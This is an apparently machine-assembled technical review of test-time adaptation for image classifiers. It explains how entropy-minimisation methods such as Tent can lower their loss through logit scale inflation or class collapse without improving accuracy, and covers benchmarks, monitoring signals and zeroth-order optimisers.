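# Shortcut solutions in unsupervised test-time objectives, and scale-invariant alternatives

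## Adapting a classifier on unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation methods repeatedly update a trained machine-learning model on unlabelled test data while it is in use. The model is usually an image classifier trained on labelled photographs. Its accuracy falls when it receives images unlike those in the training set, such as foggy roads, noisy night shots or frames from a moving camera. Nobody is available to label the new images, and the model has to classify each one straight away. After each batch of images, test-time adaptation changes the model slightly to lower a loss that is computed from the model's own outputs, without labels.

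The model as it leaves training is the source model, and the data it learned from are the source data. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in training and the one at test time:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{source}}(x, y)$$

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same, as when blur degrades a photograph of a dog. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, as when a wildlife camera records only deer for an hour. Most methods in Xiao and Snoek's survey address covariate shift. In domain adaptation, an older field, a model trains on source data and test-like data together. In test-time adaptation, the model trains without test data and adapts as it predicts.

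*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes this kind of adaptation as part of test-time learning, a wider category that covers any method that changes a model's state in response to signals at test time. The survey separates these methods from those that use more computation on an answer and typically leave the model unchanged.

### Logits, softmax and entropy

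The last layer of a classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and gives an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is "cat". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

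Prediction entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all classes are equally likely. With three classes the maximum is about 1.10, and the example above has an entropy of 0.83. Raising the logit for "cat" from 2 to 4 increases that class's probability to 0.94 and reduces the entropy to 0.27. The formula doesn't use the true label, so the entropy falls by the same amount even if the image shows a dog and the change has made the prediction worse.

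### One update of Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, made this entropy the entire loss. Tent (short for "test entropy") is the method that most later work modifies or competes with. It leaves nearly all of the network alone and changes only its normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from its input, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

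$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The common types compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over different sets of values. Batch normalisation computes them for each channel (one feature detector's output) over all the images in a batch. Group normalisation computes them for each group of channels within a single image. Layer normalisation computes them over all the features of a single example, or of a single image patch in a transformer.

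One step of Tent on a network with batch normalisation runs as follows:

1. A batch of test images arrives. Wang and colleagues used 64 at a time on ImageNet.
2. The model runs forward and predicts a class for each image. Each normalisation layer takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from this batch, in place of the values stored in training.
3. The algorithm computes the entropy of each prediction and takes the mean over the batch.
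4. Backpropagation, a backward pass through the network that computes the exact gradient of the loss, shows how the mean entropy would respond to each $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The optimiser moves these parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. All other weights stay as they were.
5. The next batch goes through the changed model.

Prediction comes before the update, so a batch benefits from its own update only if the operator runs it through the model again. The update changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues let the same loss update all the parameters, the result never beat the unadapted source model. They also pointed out that minimising entropy has a trivial solution for a single prediction, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. To guard against this, they optimised many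 predictions together through shared parameters.

On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%. Recomputing the stored means and deviations on the test data, without any entropy step, gave an error of 49.9%, so the entropy loss lowered the error by about six points. A network trained in advance on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2%.

### Why confidence seemed a fair stand-in for accuracy

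The idea is older than test-time adaptation. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, were looking for a way to use unlabelled examples beside labelled ones during training. They proposed to maximise

$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy term. Their argument rests on an assumption about the data. If the classes form well-separated clusters, few examples lie near the correct boundary between them. A boundary that cuts through a dense cluster leaves many examples with uncertain predictions, and so with high entropy. Lowering the entropy then pushes the boundary into the sparse region, where it belongs. In simulations with two classes in 50 dimensions, the entropy term reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%. Labels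 for every example would have given 10.4%.

Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption is false because the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. Performance did not suffer, because they set $\lambda$ by cross-validation (tuning a setting on held-out labelled examples), which gave a value close to zero and effectively switched off the entropy term. They also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which keeps the entropy near the boundary from becoming too small.

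Tent keeps the entropy term and drops the labelled one, and with it the means of discovering that entropy is a bad guide. Wang and colleagues justified this by observation. On CIFAR-100-C, a smaller set of corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and stronger corruption brought both higher entropy and higher loss. The reasoning has changed little since. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of when an adapting model should request labels, gives the motivation that many shifts *WISE-ATTA* (2026)

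 considers lower the model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. A push towards confidence would then restore what the corruption took away.

These observations show that a fixed model's more confident predictions are right more often, which does not imply that optimising a model to be more confident makes it right more often. Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of optimisation, by comparing the change in entropy with the change in the true loss over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss both fell for most combinations, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

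Tent also failed on some shifts. It raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers. It brought no improvement on two test sets that other researchers had built by repeating the original data collection for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Entropy minimisation is still competitive under suitable conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods on CIFAR-10-C and reports that Tent had the largest average gain, especially under the heaviest corruption. Tent was also the only one of the three whose accuracy did not change monotonically with batch size.

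### ImageNet-C and its protocols

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
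- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities. Many imitate physical effects, such as the Gaussian noise that appears in low light or the frost that forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images, so that the test measures how well a network handles corruptions it hasn't seen before. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain smaller images corrupted in the same way.

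Tent's 44.0% error is not comparable with the accuracies below, because Wang and colleagues averaged the error over all five severities, while most later studies report accuracy at severity 5 alone.

The choice of network changed after *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traced many failures to batch normalisation. The batch mean is unreliable when the batch contains very few images, and when all the images belong to one class, it reflects that class more than the corruption. Running Tent on one image at a time cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) with batch normalisation from 18.0% to 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes. Group and layer normalisation do not depend on the batch, so the usual test models are now ResNet50-GN, the same architecture with group normalisation, and ViT-Base, a vision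 transformer with layer normalisation.

Four protocols recur, and they differ in how the images arrive and how long the changes last. Accuracies in the table are averages for ResNet50-GN over the 15 corruptions at severity 5. The batch-size-one figures come from Niu and colleagues, and the rest come from *EVA-0* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

| Protocol | How the test runs | Unadapted | Tent |
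|---|---|---|---|
| Reset for each corruption | Shuffled batches of 64; the source weights return before each new corruption | 31.4% | 29.0% |
| Continual | The 15 corruptions follow one another with no reset | 31.4% | 3.5% |
| Imbalanced label order | Images arrive sorted by class | 31.4% | 23.8% |
| Batch size one | The model adapts after every single image | 30.6% | 21.5% |

Niu and colleagues built the imbalanced stream in 1,000 steps of 100 images, one step for each class. A ratio controls how strongly the current class dominates its step. Studies usually set it to infinity, so that every image in a step belongs to one class. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests shuffled and class-ordered streams, each with either resets or continual adaptation, all at batch size one. It reports 24.1% accuracy for Tent on a shuffled stream with resets.

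Tent does worse than no adaptation in every row. In the continual run it scored 24.2% on the first corruption, 6.3% on the second and 0.8% on the third. Its results also vary a lot between runs. With resets, Chen and colleagues found a mean of 23.4% over three random seeds and a standard deviation of about four points, so the 29.0% in the table comes from a fairly lucky run.

In the same study, by contrast, Tent raised ViT-Base's average accuracy from 55.5% to 59.6% with resets, and to 63.1% in the continual run. Even so, accuracy on fog fell from 65.7% to 2.3% with resets. Absolute accuracies for ViT-Base are not comparable between studies, since Niu and colleagues' unadapted model scored 29.9% and Chen and colleagues' scored 55.5%.

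Tent also needs a device that can run backpropagation, which takes far more memory than prediction. On a small edge computer, Chen and colleagues measured 3,425 MB for Tent and 917 MB for prediction alone. *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes* (Niu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rounding in a quantised model (one with low-precision weights) blocks useful gradients. Black-box models are another obstacle because their users cannot access the weights.

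With any optimiser, an operator in the field can see the entropy fall but can't check the accuracy without labels. The entropy may be falling because the model has recovered from the corruption, or because it has reached a shortcut solution, such as enlarging all its logits together or giving every image the same class. The operator therefore needs to know when a falling loss means better predictions.

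## How entropy can fall without better predictions

A shortcut is a change to the model that lowers the objective without improving the predictions. Entropy minimisation allows at least two. In scale inflation, the model enlarges all its logits together, which makes every prediction more confident without changing the predicted classes. In class collapse, the model assigns most or all inputs to the same few classes. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcuts as patterns that an extremely simple network can learn. Both changes fit that definition, since a single linear layer can produce the first by multiplying features by a constant and the second by adding a fixed vector to them.

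### Scale inflation

Take an image with logits $z$ and multiply them all by a positive number $s$. With $p$ for the resulting probabilities, the entropy becomes

$$H(s) = \ln \sum_j e^{s z_j} - s\,\mathbb{E}_p[z], \qquad \mathbb{E}_p[z] = \sum_c p_c z_c$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ is the average of the original logits, weighted by the probabilities. The derivative of the first term with respect to $s$ is also $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$. The derivative of $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ is the variance of the logits under the same weights, $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$. The two averages cancel, which leaves

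$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

Variance cannot be negative, so scaling up the logits never raises the entropy, and it leaves the entropy unchanged only if all the logits are equal. If one logit is larger than all the others, the entropy tends to zero as $s$ grows.

The earlier example had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and fox. The table shows the effect of scaling these logits, with entropy in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

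| $s$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | $dH/ds$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

The entropy falls by almost 90%, but the prediction is "cat" in every row. If the image shows a dog, the probability of the correct class drops from 0.24 to 0.018, and the cross-entropy (the loss that labelled training would use) rises from 1.4 to 4.0.

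Ordinary gradient descent moves in this direction without any search for it. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a single logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,\big(z_k - \mathbb{E}_p[z]\big)$$

A descent step therefore raises the logits above the weighted average and lowers those below it. In the example, the average is about 1.58, so the logit for "cat" rises and the other two fall, whatever the image shows. The component of this step along $z$ is proportional to $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$, so a step taken directly on the logits always enlarges them somewhat unless they are all equal. Only the rest of the step, which changes the proportions between the logits, can improve a prediction.

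Tent can enlarge the logits through the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ that it updates. Write $\hat{x}$ for the normalised features in the last normalisation layer, before its scale and shift apply. If the layer feeds a linear classifier head with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the logits are

$$z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the head has no bias, multiplying both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $s$ multiplies every logit of every image by $s$. With a bias, the same change enlarges everything except $b$, which matters less and less as $s$ grows. A vision transformer such as ViT-Base has this layout. In a residual network such as ResNet50-GN, connections carry features around the final normalisation layer, so the same effect takes a joint change to several layers in the last stage. Tent updates the parameters of all these layers anyway.

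### Why enlarging the logits does harm

If an update multiplied the logits of all images by the same constant, accuracy would not change. The model would still become overconfident, which matters if, for example, an operator has a human check predictions below some confidence threshold.

In practice an update does not scale all images alike, and Chen and colleagues argue that this is how scale inflation damages accuracy. They consider the margin $m(x)$, the gap between an image's two highest logits, and how quickly it changes as the image changes. Scaling the logits multiplies the margin and its rate of change by the same factor, so the image is no safer from a change of class than before. The image that caused the update has gained nothing. Other images pass through the same weights, however, and their logits move too. For a gradient step of size $\eta$ on image $x$ with loss $L$, the logits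 of another image $x'$ change by about

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(x)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of an image's logits with respect to the updated parameters. Even if the push on $x$ points exactly along its own logits, the matrices generally turn it, and $x'$ moves in a direction unrelated to its own prediction. A single such disturbance is small. In a long stream they add up, and some images cross a decision boundary.

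To test how destructive this can be, Chen and colleagues dropped the entropy and adapted models only to increase the logit norm, the Euclidean length of the logit vector. Accuracy fell to zero for every model, so enlarging logits through shared weights also changes the predictions. But this objective pushes the norm up harder than Tent does, because its gradient with respect to the logits has length one however long the vector becomes, whereas the gradient of the entropy shrinks as predictions become confident. The result therefore doesn't measure how much of Tent's lost accuracy comes from scale inflation. The *EVA-0* experiments give more direct evidence. In these, Chen and colleagues made the entropy independent of the logit norm, which raised the accuracy of an optimiser that doesn't use backpropagation.

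Shortcuts can also keep adaptation from improving accuracy even when it doesn't fail outright. In the *ZeroSiam* experiments, Tent adapted ViT-Base to images with changed brightness, one of the easier corruptions. Entropy dropped steeply and eventually came close to zero, while the logit norm grew and the predictions shifted towards one dominant class. Accuracy did not improve over the first 250 batches, and it fell as adaptation continued. With the *ZeroSiam* method, which penalises such shortcuts, entropy settled at a low value above zero and accuracy kept rising between batches 250 and 750.

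### Class collapse

Suppose a model assigns a probability of one to the same class on every input. Every prediction then has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so this constant output is a global minimum of Tent's loss. The model's accuracy on ImageNet's validation images is only 0.1%, because the 1,000 classes are equally common. A perfect classifier with full confidence also has zero entropy, so its loss is the same. Wang and colleagues relied on optimising many predictions together as a safeguard in Tent, but this does not exclude the constant output, since the model can predict the same class for the whole batch.

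The formula for the logits shows how the updated parameters can produce it. It splits into a part that depends on the image and a part that is the same for every image:

$$z(x) = W\big(\gamma \odot \hat{x}(x)\big) + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

Moving $\beta$ towards the head's weights for class $k$ raises that class's logit on every image. If this constant part of the logits grows large enough relative to the part that depends on the image, the image no longer affects the predicted class. Scaling all the logits is a separate shortcut, because it keeps the two parts in proportion. Both shortcuts lower the entropy, and they can occur in the same run.

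The entropy loss does not help a collapsed model recover. When $p_k = 1$, the weighted average of the logits equals $z_k$ and all other probabilities are zero, so every derivative $\partial H/\partial z_k$ is zero. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on ResNet50-GN with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the gradient norm rose sharply and then dropped to almost zero as the model came to predict a single class for all images. At severity 3, the gradient norm stayed in a stable range and the model kept predicting many classes.

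Optimising for longer can lower accuracy on hard data and raise it on easy data. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) reports Tent's accuracy after one and five passes over the same ImageNet-C images, using a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. With the extra passes, accuracy fell from 32.7% to 16.0% on Gaussian noise and from 27.5% to 1.3% on contrast, but rose from 47.2% to 49.0% on motion blur.

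### A two-dimensional model of failure

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, studied much longer adaptation using a benchmark they built, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one corruption blends smoothly into the next over 7.5 million images. On the easiest version of CCC, an unadapted ResNet-50 scored 34.1%. Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on the test data raised this to 42.6%. Tent, which adds the entropy step to the same recomputation, scored 3.9%, so the entropy step causes the loss of accuracy. Press and colleagues call a model "collapsed" once its accuracy falls below the unadapted model's. Their term is broader than class collapse, because accuracy can fall that far while the model still predicts many classes.

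To understand such failures they constructed a problem with only two adjustable numbers:

1. The data consist of 300,000 points in a plane, drawn equally from two classes. Each class is an elongated Gaussian cloud, and the centres of the clouds lie apart along one axis, the class direction.
2. The model is a batch-normalisation layer followed by a linear layer with one output and no bias. A sigmoid function turns the output into the probability of one class. The model learns from clean, labelled points.
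3. The distribution shift rotates the data by 20 degrees and adds noise, mostly across the class direction.
4. Tent then adapts the two scale parameters of the normalisation layer for 60,000 steps, with the whole dataset as one batch.

The two scales set both the direction of the decision boundary and the size of the outputs. With a noise variance of 4 across the class direction, Tent turned the boundary to a position with high accuracy and kept it there. With a variance of 25, it moved the boundary through the same high-accuracy region to a position with low entropy and low accuracy. The strong noise spreads the points far apart in a direction almost unrelated to their class. A boundary that cuts across this spread is far from most points, so the model is confident about nearly all of them.

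Entropy minimisation can lead this model to divide the data wrongly while still predicting both classes about equally often. The data are centred and the model has no offset, so any boundary it can draw has about half the points on each side. This failure is therefore not class collapse, and counting the predicted classes would not reveal it.

The toy model also predicts that the scale parameters keep growing during adaptation. Press and colleagues found this growth in a long run of a ResNet-50 with ETA, a variant of Tent that filters and reweights the test images. The growth appeared in all layers, but only after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights would not have warned of the collapse in advance.

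On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes of small images, Tent did not collapse even after 100 million images. Press and colleagues take this as a reason to test methods on ImageNet-scale data.

### How an existing bias grows

The toy model explains how minimising entropy can lead to a bad boundary, but not why a large classifier settles on one particular class. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a bias that exists before the first update. They trained ResNet50-GN to find tumours in breast-tissue images from one hospital, adapted it to images from other hospitals by minimising entropy, and compared the classes it predicted before and after adaptation. They made the same comparison on ImageNet-C.

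| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before adaptation, the model already classified a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog gives an image some of the visual statistics of a geyser. At hospital 5, the unadapted model classified 85% of the samples as normal, though only half were.

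Their explanation starts with Tent's unchanged classifier head, which fixes the boundaries between classes in feature space, so only the features move. The distribution shift pushes images of several classes into the region of one class, where they merge with the images that belong there. The entropy loss then makes each prediction in the region more confident. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, so the whole merged group moves deeper into the region and draws in ambiguous images from nearby. Each update starts from a more skewed state than the last, until the model assigns nearly every image to one class.

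The same loss corrected the bias at hospital 4, where the share of "normal" predictions moved from 62.8% to within three percentage points of the true share. The starting state seems to determine whether entropy minimisation corrects a bias or amplifies it. The four cases do not establish a threshold, and on their own they show only that a large initial bias and collapse occur together. Stronger evidence that the initial bias causes collapse comes from a further experiment, in which Nielen and colleagues gave each predicted class equal weight in the loss and the collapses at the hospitals stopped.

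In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues put more emphasis on individual noisy images with large gradients, which they think can make the model collapse. Their measurements are nevertheless consistent with an initial bias. They averaged the features of a batch, passed the average through the classifier head, and measured how far the entropy of that prediction fell below its maximum, $\ln C$. This gap should be small if the model treats all classes evenly, because the average feature should then belong to no particular class. The gap was larger at severity 5 than at severity 3 before adaptation began, and in the run that collapsed it grew at an accelerating rate from early on. The two explanations are compatible, since a few large gradients could well make an existing bias grow faster.

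### Other losses based on confidence

Replacing the entropy with another measure of confidence does not by itself remove the shortcuts. Four alternatives have appeared in this field:

- Pseudo-label cross-entropy, $-\ln p_{c^*}$, treats the model's own top class $c^*$ as if it were the correct label.
- Negative squared probability, $-\sum_c p_c^2$, falls as the probability concentrates on one class.
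- The soft likelihood ratio, $-\sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$, compares each class with all the others together.
- Free energy, $-\ln \sum_c e^{z_c}$, uses the logits before softmax. *TEA* (2023), a method that treats the classifier as a model of the input data, defines the energy of an image this way.

The table applies all of them to the logits 2, 1 and 0, multiplied by $s$.

| Loss | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=4$ | Lower bound |
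|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Pseudo-label cross-entropy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Negative squared probability | −0.51 | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1 |
| Soft likelihood ratio | 0.03 | −1.32 | −3.83 | none |
| Free energy | −2.41 | −4.14 | −8.02 | none |

Scaling lowers every loss in the table. For pseudo-label cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to $s$ is $-(z_{c^*} - \mathbb{E}_p[z])$, which is never positive because the top logit cannot be below the average. For negative squared probability, it is $-2\sum_c p_c^2 (z_c - \mathbb{E}_p[z])$, which is never positive because larger logits have larger probabilities. Like entropy, both losses reach their minimum when the model puts all the probability on the same class for every input, so they also allow class collapse.

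Mummadi and colleagues designed the soft likelihood ratio because entropy has little effect on confident predictions. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy is largest when the model is about 82% sure and fades above that, so less reliable predictions dominate the update. The likelihood ratio keeps a strong gradient at high confidence. For the same reason, it has no lower bound, and they acknowledge that a network could reduce it just by making its logits ever larger. They froze the top layers of the network to keep the scale of the logits roughly constant. They also added a term for class diversity, since a network could otherwise lower the likelihood ratio without limit by predicting the same class for every input.

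Unlike entropy, free energy isn't a function of the probabilities. Adding the same positive number to every logit lowers free energy by that number without changing any predictions, which is an even simpler shortcut than scaling. The derivative of free energy with respect to each logit is $-p_k$, so minimising it pushes all the logits up, and the highest one most. Scaling up the logits also lowers free energy whenever their probability-weighted average is positive. Free energy minimised alone is therefore at least as vulnerable to shortcuts as entropy.

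*TEA* does not minimise the free energy alone. It aims to maximise the likelihood of the test images,

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z_\theta}$$

where $Z_\theta$ sums the same quantity over all possible inputs. Adding a constant to every logit now multiplies the numerator and $Z_\theta$ by the same factor, so the gain cancels. Making all inputs score higher brings no benefit, and the test images have to score higher than other inputs. Computing $Z_\theta$ is the difficulty, and it prevents direct maximisation. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), which also maximises this kind of likelihood, reports stable confidence and falling calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) during adaptation, and concludes that energy minimisation improves the features and does more than raise confidence. Since the energy term alone can fall through a plain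 shift of the logits, the benefit must depend on the comparison with other inputs. Even the full likelihood gives no guarantee against class collapse. It depends on the sum over classes, and a single class could supply nearly all of that sum for every image.

Chen and colleagues compared entropy with three of these losses on ViT-Base, in a stream sorted by class at severity 5. The unadapted model scored 29.9%. Entropy raised this to 47.3%, negative squared probability to 45.8%, the soft likelihood ratio to 44.0% and pseudo-label cross-entropy to 43.2%. The *ZeroSiam* remedy raised each score by a further 17 to 18 points. These similar gains suggest that the four losses share a weakness.

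### Signs during a run

An operator can compute several quantities from the model's outputs without labels. The logit norm is the obvious sign of scale inflation. For class collapse, Chen and colleagues used centre dominance, the length of the average logit vector divided by the typical length of a single one:

$$\text{centre dominance} = \frac{\lVert \bar{z} \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

Three images with the logits (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2) are assigned to three different classes, and their average logits are zero, so the centre dominance ratio is zero. Adding (6, −3, −3) to each gives the first class the highest logit for all three images and raises the ratio to 0.97. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so centre dominance rises with class collapse but not with scale inflation.

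In the *ZeroSiam* experiments, Chen and colleagues tracked the logit norm and centre dominance for ResNet50-GN on images with snow, at severity 5 and in shuffled order. Under Tent, the norm rose rapidly, centre dominance increased, and the model collapsed. Under *ZeroSiam*, the norm grew slowly and then levelled off, centre dominance declined, and accuracy was higher. Both methods used the same learning rate in this comparison, but in the main experiments on this network Tent's rate is ten times lower than *ZeroSiam*'s (0.00025 against 0.0025), so how fast the norm grows may depend on the learning rate.

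The logit norm is a flawed measure of scale because adding a constant to all the logits changes the norm but not the probabilities. Subtracting each image's mean logit before measuring avoids this problem and also stops the constant from inflating centre dominance.

A third check is to count how many classes the model predicts over a stretch of the stream, or to measure how strongly its outputs favour a few of them. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested a measure of the latter kind, prediction concentration, in runs with ETA on the hardest version of CCC. The measure, computed from averaged logits, had an absolute correlation with accuracy of 0.88. To test whether very large logits alone could explain this, the study repeated the calculation without the largest tenth of them, and the correlation was still 0.77. This method and benchmark were chosen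 because they show clear collapse, and the link may be weaker where accuracy declines gradually. The study also found that logits grow as a model nears collapse, because the model gives large values to a small set of dominant classes, so a rising norm can accompany either shortcut.

These checks need a stretch of data that contains many classes. In a stream sorted by class, a correct model may predict the same class for a hundred images in a row, and its average logit vector will point towards that class. Chen and colleagues raise this problem for methods that subtract the average, and it also affects monitoring.

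### Equal entropies and unequal accuracies

A collapsed model usually has abnormally low entropy, so entropy can help detect collapse. At less extreme values, it is a poor guide to which of two adapted models is better. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested DeYO, an entropy method that first discards images whose predictions seem unreliable. They ran it five times on images with zoom blur at severity 5, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the random seed between runs.

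| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The five models' entropies differ by at most 0.008, while their accuracies differ by up to 12 points. The correlation between entropy and accuracy is about 0.1, although five runs are too few to estimate it well. All five models moved a similar distance from the source weights, between 0.88 and 0.95, but ended up about 0.5 apart on average. Shamsi and colleagues conclude that entropy underspecifies the solution, meaning that many different parameter settings reach the same low entropy but produce different boundaries between the classes.

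None of these models had collapsed to chance accuracy, so an alarm for extremely low entropy would not have gone off. An operator who kept the run with the lowest entropy would have chosen the model with 34.6% accuracy over the one with 45.1%.

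## Why optimisers without backpropagation may be more exposed

A gradient-free optimiser can adapt a model where backpropagation is unavailable. It changes some parameters at random, measures the loss with forward passes, and moves towards the changes that lowered it. In *EVA-0*, Chen and colleagues argue that such optimisers are more prone to shortcuts than backpropagation under the same loss. They support this with a proof about noise and with measurements of the logits under both kinds of optimiser. The proof is correct, but their conclusion is broader than what it proves. Some results from other studies support the conclusion, and others count against it.

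### Estimating a gradient from loss values

Zeroth-order methods for test-time adaptation mostly use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which disturbs all the adjustable parameters at once. One step of the one-sided version runs as follows, with $\theta$ for the parameters and $L$ for the loss:

1. The algorithm runs a test batch through the current model and records $L(\theta)$. This pass also supplies the predictions.
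2. It draws a vector $u$ with one random number for each parameter, usually from a standard normal distribution.
3. It adds $\varepsilon u$ to the parameters, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, runs the same batch again and records $L(\theta + \varepsilon u)$.
4. It divides the change in loss by $\varepsilon$, which gives the slope of the loss along $u$, and multiplies $u$ by this slope:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + \varepsilon u) - L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}\, u$$

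5. It restores the parameters and takes a step of size $\eta$ against the estimate, so that $\theta$ becomes $\theta - \eta \hat{g}$.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the true gradient is (3, 1). For simplicity, let each entry of $u$ be either 1 or −1. If $u$ is (1, 1), the slope along it is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). If $u$ is (1, −1), the slope is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). The opposite vectors, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same estimates, so the average over all four draws is the true gradient, (3, 1). But half of the draws give the second parameter the wrong sign, because both entries of the estimate come from a single measured slope, which mostly reflects the first parameter.

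Two-sided SPSA measures the loss on both sides of the current parameters:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(\theta + \varepsilon u) - L(\theta - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\, u$$

Two-sided SPSA removes an error that comes from the curvature of the loss. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ along $u$ changes the loss by the slope times $\varepsilon$, plus a curvature term proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The curvature term is the same on both sides, so it cancels in the difference. Two-sided SPSA also takes two forward passes, but neither uses the undisturbed model, so a clean prediction would need a third. Chen and colleagues avoid the third pass by using the average of the two disturbed outputs, which is close to the clean output when $\varepsilon$ is small.

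The size of the disturbance, $\varepsilon$, affects accuracy in practice. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) present a two-sided method called CAZO in *Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 69.0% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Accuracy fell to 61.0% with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which they suspect was due to numerical noise, and to 44.1% with $\varepsilon = 1$, where the two measurements no longer describe the loss near the current parameters.

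Averaging over several draws makes the estimate more reliable. *FOZO* (Wang and Wang, 2026) repeats the two-sided measurement for $n$ random vectors and averages the results, which takes $2n$ forward passes. To save memory, it stores only each vector's random seed and regenerates the vector when it updates the parameters.

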